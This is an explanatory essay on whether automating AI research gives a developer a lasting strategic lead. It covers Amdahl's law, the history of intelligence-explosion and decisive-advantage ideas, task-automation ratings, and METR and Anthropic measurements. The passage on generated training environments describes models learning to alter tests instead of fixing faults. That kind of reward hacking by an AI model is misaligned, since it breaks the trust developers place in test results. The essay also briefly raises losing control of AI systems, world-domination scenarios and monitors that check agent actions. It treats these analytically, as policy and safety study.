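# Automating AI model development as a source of strategic advantage in business, politics and war

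## The claim that automating AI development gives a lead

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. A few years ago people did nearly all of this work. Now frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hand much of it to their models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems produce most of the code inside these companies, which was not the case even a year earlier. The paper's 22 authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

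Companies have a clear reason to want to be first to automate AI development. If AI systems can do research, the company with the best systems has some of the best researchers, and it can use them to build even better systems. People have argued from this to conclusions ranging from a few months' advantage in the market to dominance over every other state. The argument has more steps than it seems, and following them takes some knowledge of how developers make a model.

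### Building a frontier model

Engineers start work on a new large language model by gathering text, code and images, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and low-quality material, then add synthetic data, which other models have generated. Synthetic data has become important because people don't write fast enough to meet the demand for new data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will not support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

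At the same time, researchers choose the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), its size and many settings for the training process. Testing every choice at full size would take too much compute (computing hardware and running time), so they train small models, compare them and extrapolate to larger ones. Nobody knows exactly how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. This matters because it determines how much compute a developer needs to test one idea.

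The next step is the first large training run, called pre-training. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Frontier runs can take three months or more.

After this run, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training teaches it to carry out tasks. Developers show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each exercise needs an "environment", a simulated setting with a task and a way to score the result. Reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

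In the last stage, testing, staff measure what the model can do, look for faults and dangerous abilities, and decide whether to release it. Researchers inside the company often start working with a new model before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

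AI development needs both people and compute. Toner and colleagues divide the human work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Engineers write the code, make sure experiments do not crash, fix bugs, build environments and assemble data. Compute is used for large training runs, for the experiments that precede them, and for running the finished models. Scientists need it to test their ideas, and using more of it without new ideas produces a bigger version of last year's model.

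Automating AI research lets a developer turn compute into research labour, because an AI researcher is itself a program that runs on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. However, the AI researchers would have to share those chips with their experiments.

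### Automation, speed-up, lead and gap

Partial automation means that AI systems do a large share of the tasks while people still set directions and make the main decisions. Under full automation, AI systems drive the entire process. As an example of partial automation, an employee of a frontier developer told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues do not sharply separate tasks where AI helps a person from tasks where it replaces one, since real workflows mix the two.

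The speed-up, written *s*, is the factor by which a developer's rate of progress rises because of automation. With *s* = 2, the developer makes a year's usual progress in six months. This is easy to confuse with the speed of single tasks. One researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but a research project also contains the tasks that he would not have chosen. Suppose that AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. If the pieces of work have to follow one another, then

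*s* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If 60 per cent of the work goes ten times faster, the overall speedup *s* is about 2.2. Even if that 60 per cent took no time at all, *s* would be only 2.5, because the other 40 per cent would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

A lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between what the two developers' best models can do at the same moment. The same lead can produce very different gaps, depending on how fast both developers progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead has models that manage tasks twice as long as the follower's. If both developers speed up so that the length doubles every two months, the same lead amounts to three doublings, and the leader's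 models manage tasks eight times as long.

### Five links

With these terms the claim becomes a chain:

1. One organisation automates its AI research before its rivals do.
2. Automation lets it develop new models faster.
3. Because it develops faster, it moves ahead of its rivals.
4. It can turn the lead into money, force or influence.
5. The lead lasts long enough for this to matter.

Any of the five steps in the argument can fail even if the others hold. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about one in three.

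There are reasons to expect AI developers to automate their research before, say, drug companies do, but they apply to all frontier developers alike. AI research suits automation unusually well because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and developers hold better data on their own work than anyone else does. Toner and colleagues add that the staff of a frontier developer know their models' strengths and can tailor new ones to research tasks. Chan and colleagues quote statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that AI has a part in most or nearly all of their technical work. If several companies automate at the same time, none of them gains a lead by being first.

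Automating AI development does not guarantee that it goes faster. A developer can automate all its coding and still wait three months for a training run to finish, or wait for chips to become available to test its ideas. A faster developer gains a lead only if its rivals speed up less and cannot learn its discoveries from publications, departing employees or the product itself.

Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether a lead in automating AI research would convert into something useful. Some thought it obvious that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, which an AI company does not have about factories or hospitals. Toner and colleagues trace the dispute to two properties. One is sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. The other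 is how much a field depends on trial and error in the physical world, where each experiment must wait for the result of the last. A developer with a lead may also gain little power over others if it sells its best model to everyone, even if that model transforms the economy.

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts compared with the adoption lag, which is the time between having a technology and being organised to use it well. If an army needs two years to buy a system, train with it and change its plans, a six-month lead in the underlying model will end before the first unit is ready.

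### From Good to partial automation

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He proposed to educate a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to advance explosively after that, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought America and Russia might build the first two machines, which would presumably choose to connect themselves into one. He wanted there to be a single machine eventually, under the United Nations, because he feared conflict between several. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) called the process an "intelligence explosion", a name still used today. The paper opens with the claim that the survival of mankind depends on building such a machine early, and who would own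 it was not Good's main worry.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made ownership a central question by asking whether one project could come to dictate the future. He called the superiority this would require a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's guide to the relevant chapter, defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom noted that leading technological projects in the past were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is enough depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in all areas. In a fast takeoff, a second project might start only slightly later and still be far inferior when the first one finishes.

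In the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. He wrote that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the advantage is enormous. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everybody else. By the same reckoning, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold rise. This is still a good objection to the idea that a small laboratory could suddenly take over. It is weaker against today's developers, which according to Chan and colleagues are committing more capital, as a share of US national output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

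*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) tried to make Bostrom's case without relying on an abrupt jump. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A three-year lead would then be worth as much as a lead of 30 to 300 years in the original. He also outlined how a project could build up a lead without doing more research than the rest of the world. Every project can use all published discoveries plus the ones it has kept to itself, so the project with the most private discoveries stays ahead. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, but later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake", so that estimate deserves no weight. It is still true, as a matter of arithmetic, that a lead of a given length is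 worth more when progress is faster, but this does not show that anyone can hold such a lead.

Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. If they are right, any lead that automation gives today comes from partial automation, with people and AI systems working together. They also expect automation to bring a major competitive edge within the AI industry, and they list this as one reason companies will pursue it. Secrecy could add to that edge. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought observed in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that a developer has a motive to keep its newest models private once internal systems drive most of its progress.

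The claim has a modest version, in which the organisation that automates first gains a lead of some months, and a strong version, in which it gains permanent dominance. *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, states the strong version without qualification, saying that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Chan and colleagues say more cautiously that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresaw this might strike first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this danger to argue against racing. It argues that if superintelligence does bring decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI systems and of damage to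 liberal democracy.

Evidence that automating AI development can give a temporary lead does little to show that it can give permanent dominance. A company can gain a few profitable months from a small speed-up that its competitors match the following year. Permanent dominance requires that progress keep accelerating, that the leader keep its methods secret and find a way to turn software into military force, and that other powers fail to stop it.

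### The disagreement among experts

The CSET workshop brought together people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half of closed-door discussion. Participants agreed that frontier developers were already using their best models to build better ones, and most expected this to increase. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they differed widely on how likely it was. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

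Toner and colleagues found that participants repeatedly misunderstood one another because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds. In one scenario, AI takes over a growing share of the work, the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and the progress already made overcomes each obstacle. A small lead could then become very large. In a variant that begins the same way, automation keeps spreading, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. A follower would then have time to catch up.

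Which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which compares growth in AI research labour with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research, but warn that the data are limited and the models simplified.

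Other participants applied Amdahl's law. AI would write the code and run the experiments, but people would still have to devise research programmes and operate data centres, and that work would limit the speed of progress. A rival that automated the same tasks a year later would then reach the same speed, and the leader would keep only what it had gained during that year. Participants also described an "expanding pie", in which progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. The best people would then remain a source of advantage, as they are now.

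Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will show in advance which picture is right, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When the workshop met, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To a sceptic this showed a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools that someone would soon improve. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous. It may be the first step towards automating all the tasks, or it may show only that coding is unusually easy to specify and check, in which case fast progress brings developers sooner to the tasks that are hard to automate. Fourteen months after the workshop, Chan and colleagues, who lean towards the faster view, still had no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

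## Which steps of building a model AI systems now do

How much automation can speed up a developer depends on which tasks AI systems have taken over and how much of each task they can do without help. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to use here, because one listed task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

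*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks down the work of a frontier developer in more detail. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, includes watching training runs and rescuing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do.

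| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
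| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI admits its ratings are quite subjective. The list also describes the work as people do it now, and some tasks may disappear without anyone automating them. For example, human researchers write memos to tell colleagues what an experiment found, but AI systems may share results in other ways.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied the scale to its own work and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on Slack messages and other internal records and placed about a quarter of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI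 systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

In much of the automated work, a program proposes something, runs a quick test of it and uses the score to make its next proposal. This loop works well if the score is easy to obtain and measures what the developer wants. Researchers were using it to design neural networks years before language models could write useful code.

### Architecture search

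In neural architecture search, a program chooses the layout of a neural network. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, the program picked one of four heights and one of four widths for the filters (small grids of numbers that slide over the image), and one of four options for how many filters to use. That makes 64 possible layers, so a network of 15 layers can take about 10<sup>27</sup> forms, not counting the optional connections between layers.

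A second neural network, the controller, wrote these strings. For each string, a program built the network, trained it for 50 passes over 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. A reward *R*, which rose with that accuracy, then served to adjust the controller's parameters *θ* in the direction

(1/*m*) Σ (*R*<sub>k</sub> − *b*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *P*(*a*<sub>k</sub>; *θ*).

Here *m* is the number of networks in the batch, *P*(*a*<sub>k</sub>; *θ*) is the probability that the controller proposes network *a*<sub>k</sub>, and *b* is a running average of earlier results. The controller became more likely to propose networks similar to one that beat the average, and less likely to propose networks similar to one that did worse.

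After 12,800 trials, Zoph and Le took the best network, tuned a few of its training settings and trained it in full. It misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, against 3.74 per cent for the best comparable human design, and ran slightly faster. The search used 800 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at once. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives the duration as two weeks, which is about 31 years of work for a single chip. The method replaced some expert labour with a great deal of compute, for an improvement of 0.09 percentage points. A larger search space may contain better networks, but it also makes them harder to find. When the controller could choose the filters' step size as well, the best network's error was 6.01 per cent, compared with 5.50 per cent when Zoph and Le fixed the step size themselves.

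Later methods needed far less computation. With "weight sharing", all candidate networks use one common set of parameters, so the whole search takes about as much computation as fully training a single network. However, it was unclear how much the search procedures contributed to the results. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared them with a program that drew architectures at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. On CIFAR-10, its best network had an error of 2.85 per cent, against the 2.89 per cent published for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language task, random search and ENAS were almost level. DARTS, another leading method, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

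If random draws do nearly as well as a learned search, much of the success probably comes from the set of options, which people chose. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly. The early successes were therefore weaker evidence for automated design than they seemed.

Language models can propose any change they can write as code, rather than choosing from a fixed set of options. Chen, Dohan and So used them for architecture search in 2023, in a method named EvoPrompting. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 as a general tool for improving programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an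 evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model to modify them. It compiles and scores the new versions, and adds only the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety among the stored programs so the search does not settle too early on one approach.

For architecture search, the starting code would define a model, and the evaluator would train a small version and report its error. A language model can write a candidate in minutes at most, but testing it can take far longer. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) sought a better bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size, and each trial took about five hours on one GPU. Because rounding errors can make a result look better than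 it is, the researchers recalculated the final result in exact fractions. Architecture search has no such exact check, so a developer has to train a large model to find out whether a design that works in a small one also works at that size.

### Data curation

Cost also limits how developers use AI to filter training data. A developer may have billions of documents from the internet, and having a capable model judge whether each one is worth training on would be very expensive. The model therefore grades only a sample, for instance from 0 to 5 for how much a reader could learn from the text. Engineers then train a small classifier to predict the grades and use it to filter the whole pool.

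The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters and the amount of text it processes. Suppose the pool contains 10 billion documents, the large model grades 500,000 of them, and the classifier has a thousandth as many parameters as the large model. Running the classifier on the whole pool then takes 1/1,000 of the compute the large model would need to read everything, and the grading takes another 1/20,000, for a total of about 0.1%.

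The grades are only a guess at what makes good training data. Engineers test that guess by training two small models with the same compute, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered, and comparing their scores. An AI system can write the grading instructions, train the classifier, launch the trial runs and revise the instructions based on the results. People still have to decide which tests the trial models should do well on. A filter that favours textbook prose may raise scores on school-style questions while discarding forum threads in which programmers explain how they fixed an unusual fault. The trials may not reveal this loss, because small models could not have used those threads anyway.

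AI models write new training material, called synthetic data, for example by rewording documents, inventing exercises or solving problems step by step. A checker then removes the failures. A program can test generated code by running it, or compare a numerical answer with the known one, but it cannot verify a historical essay in the same way. Mistakes the checker misses enter the next model's training data, along with the generating model's style and patterns of reasoning.

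Training environments need more than text. To generate a programming environment, a model might take existing software, insert a fault, describe the symptoms and add tests that pass only once the fault is repaired. Other runs of the model then attempt the task, partly to find out whether it has the right difficulty. Difficulty matters because reinforcement learning of language models relies on the same principle as Zoph and Le's formula. If all attempts at a task get the same score, *R* − *b* is zero and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time fails all eight in 92 per cent of cases. If it succeeds half the time, all eight attempts have the same outcome in less than 1 per cent of cases.

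An environment stops being useful for training once the model solves it every time, so developers need harder ones as their models improve. This explains the appeal of the arrangement described at the CSET workshop, in which one employee used AI tools to produce around a thousand environments. That number is weak evidence of their quality, though. If the generated tests have a loophole, training teaches the model to exploit it, for instance by altering the tests instead of fixing the fault. Someone has to inspect the environments, or build an automated inspector and check that it works.

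Outsiders cannot easily tell how much automated curation improves frontier models. Toner and colleagues point out that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Developers have little reason to publish a good recipe for training data.

### Training runs

A training run is easier to measure. Engineers know how long it takes, what it costs and whether it has crashed.

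One way to make a run cheaper is to improve its kernels, the short programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. Two kernels can produce the same result at very different speeds, depending on how they move numbers between the chip's memory and its processors. Few engineers are good at writing them, and the work starts again with each new kind of chip. The task suits an automated loop because a computer can time a kernel and check its output against a known answer. *Autopoiesis* (2026) cites KernelEvolve, a system Meta has described that writes kernels for its own mix of AI chips. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists at least three other kernel-writing systems published between October 2025 and March 2026. If the tests are too narrow, the loop can still produce a kernel that is fast and correct on every test input but returns wrong numbers on others.

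Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model being tested rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

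Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for frontier runs, so it contains much less waste. The figure therefore does not show that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, let alone develops them that much faster. The comparison with a person also covers at most one working day, and the same person might get much further in a month.

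Even a real 52-fold improvement in training code would have a smaller effect on development as a whole. Suppose that developers spend 30 per cent of their time waiting for training code to run, and all of that code becomes 52 times faster. By the formula for Amdahl's law,

*s* = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/52) ≈ 1.4.

Comparing the two models is more useful than either multiple alone, because both worked on the same task and the multiple rose from 3 to 52 in only 11 months.

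Faster code does not help much if a training run has poor settings. Engineers have to choose how much to adjust the parameters at each step, how much text to put in each batch and how to divide the compute between a larger model and more data. To choose, they train a series of small models, fit a curve to the errors and extend it to larger models. AI agents can do most of this work by launching the runs, collecting the results and fitting the curves.

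Extrapolating from small training runs can mislead. More training can remove part of a model's error. Suppose that with setting A this part is 1.00 in a small run and shrinks by 20 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, while with setting B it is 1.06 but shrinks by 22 per cent. A is better in the small run, but with a thousand times more compute B is better, at 0.503 against 0.512. A program that compared only small runs would choose A. To detect the reversal, engineers need runs of several sizes and must accurately measure small differences in how fast the error shrinks.

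AI systems can also diagnose breakdowns in training. A failed chip, a software update or an unstable calculation can stop a large run or damage the model without anyone noticing. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another on the running jobs, found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the same work would normally take two to three days.

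This is one incident, chosen by the company, and it involved a crash, which is easy to notice and easy to confirm as fixed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, write that monitoring a large run involves rules of thumb and quick interventions, and that data on how well AI systems help with it are still limited. A sudden rise in a model's error is harder to judge than a crash, because it may correct itself or may be the first sign that several days of training are wasted. An engineer has to decide whether to wait or to return to an earlier saved version, and may never find out whether the other choice would have been better.

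### The experiment loop

Developers also run experiments to find new methods. In 2024 interviews for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described their work as a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results. Thinking of hypotheses and implementing them were both crucial, but implementation took most of the time. Six of the eight participants predicted that AI systems able to handle realistic engineering and debugging tasks on their own would automate a substantial share of researchers' working hours.

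AI systems have since become much better at implementation. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than finding one, because someone has already chosen the question and shown that the experiment works.

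In April 2026, Anthropic published an attempt at the entire cycle. Agents based on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score placed each method between two reference points, the performance of the weak supervisor (the floor) and that of the strong model after training on correct answers (the ceiling):

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

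The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with agents working in parallel. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week.

Assuming a 40-hour week, the agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, although at $22.50 an hour they cost far less than researchers at a frontier developer. Two other limits are more serious. People had chosen a problem with a clear numerical score, which suits an automated loop. Anthropic also says that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. That is a major drawback for a developer, which runs small experiments to improve large models.

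Choosing what to do next is harder to test, because the right choice is often unclear even afterwards. Anthropic tested it using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

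Anthropic acknowledges that the selection favours the models. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates hold generally, a researcher would have to be wrong in about two-thirds of decisions before the models' suggestions were better more than half the time. A researcher who knew when to doubt a plan could still benefit from a second opinion, but knowing when to doubt is part of good judgement.

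There is some evidence that models can help rank research ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Rejecting bad ideas before testing them could free a lot of compute for better ones. But choosing between two given ideas is a much narrower task than deciding what a company should investigate for the next six months.

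People still make most of the choices about which problems matter, what counts as success, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR found that human researchers were still in control in November 2026 and that AI contributed mainly as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

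People also review what the systems produce, and there is now much more of it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. It has added an automated reviewer. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors, so review could become weaker as the volume of code grows.

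### What a rival could buy or copy

Rivals can copy the search loops quickly. The paper on AlphaEvolve came out in June 2025, and by October *CodeEvolve* (2025) had presented an open-source agent of the same kind. Another, OpenEvolve, appeared the same year. Rivals can ask a language model for variations on a program and keep the best ones without Google's code. They can also copy data filtering, because grading data, training a classifier and testing on small models are steps simple enough to reproduce from a description.

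A rival can also buy access to a strong coding model if the developer sells it. The model could repair the rival's training jobs or write its kernels much as it does for its own developer. But the best models may not be for sale, which would limit a rival that relies on purchased models to whatever the leader has released. The Indian Express reports that the recent acceleration METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models, with training runs completed between July and October 2026.

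The results of the loops are harder to transfer to another company than the loops themselves. A kernel tuned for one company's chips may be slow or useless on another's. A developer needs records of its own earlier runs, including the failures, to extrapolate well from small runs, and nobody publishes those records. Grades for training documents and the outcomes of thousands of trial models are just as private. An employee who moves to a competitor can remember that a method worked, and roughly why, but not all the measurements that went into it.

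Running large numbers of agents also requires infrastructure. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and a monitoring system checked every action before it took effect. A rival with the same models would still need chips to run them, a codebase that agents could safely change, and staff able to direct them. It could buy or build these, but that would take longer than downloading an open-source program.

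Anthropic's caution suggests that knowledge of methods is still valuable. The company removed much of the detail from METR's public report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Those details would be of little use to competitors if the gains depended entirely on Anthropic's private data and machines, so McCandlish evidently thinks that other developers could apply them.

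## How much automation has sped up development

Four measures of how much AI helped Anthropic in 2026 seem inconsistent at first. By the company's ratings, Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August. In the second quarter, staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In October, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Yet outside investigators concluded that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

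All four can be roughly right because they measure different things: the share of the work that AI does, research output (crudely measured by code), individual productivity, and the rate at which models improve. Faster coding, for example, does not help while a researcher waits for chips. We can estimate the speed-up *s* only from the rate at which models improve, after subtracting the part that had other causes.

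### The share of the work

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could completely hand over up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. A year later the company rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 ("Leads"). These figures do not form a trend, because the first came from engineers' reports of what they could delegate and the second from ratings of internal records.

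The share of work that is automated is also a poor measure of how much faster development has become. If the AL4 tasks used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, *s* would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, by Amdahl's law. A larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks in which AI only assists or collaborates, which fits METR's finding that AI served Anthropic's researchers mainly as an assistant.

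Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the ratings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and coming close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the ones AI has already taken over.

### The productivity of individuals

The cleanest way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to compare similar work done with and without it. METR did this with open-source developers, deciding at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent longer).

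That result is now out of date, and METR's later trial pointed towards a speedup. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers who had returned from the earlier trial finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimated saving was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

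METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed up these developers by late 2025, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. Developers who expect AI to save them a lot of time have reason to avoid a trial that may forbid them to use it, or to leave out the tasks it would help with most. The trial is then left with the developers and tasks that AI helps least. This problem grows as the tools improve, so such a trial is unlikely to establish how much faster AI makes a researcher at a frontier AI company today.

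Developers can also estimate the speed-up by asking their researchers. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that argument and judged the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

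By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

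An honest answer of 12 can mislead in at least two ways. The employee may be thinking only of the tasks for which AI is useful. If those made up 55 per cent of the job and went 12 times faster, the whole job would go only about twice as fast. Or the employee may be counting work that nobody would have done without AI. Someone who now builds ten charts for every experiment can truthfully say that drawing them by hand would take 12 times as long, even though the company managed well enough with one before.

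### From code to research

Counting what people produce avoids some of these problems, but research has no natural unit of output. Code is easy to count, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies about a researcher's total output.

A simple economic model shows how such an inference works. Suppose that research output is proportional to

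*C*<sup>a</sup> *N*<sup>1−a</sup>,

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is all the other work a researcher does, and *a* says how much code contributes. If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>a</sup>. With *a* = 0.4 that is 2.3, and with *a* = 0.3 it is 1.9. More code helps, but it cannot fully replace deciding what to test and making sense of the results.

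Kwa estimated the gain from coding agents with several standard models, and every estimate was above a factor of 2. These estimates depend on his assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and with *a* = 0.4 output rises only by a factor of 1.7. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

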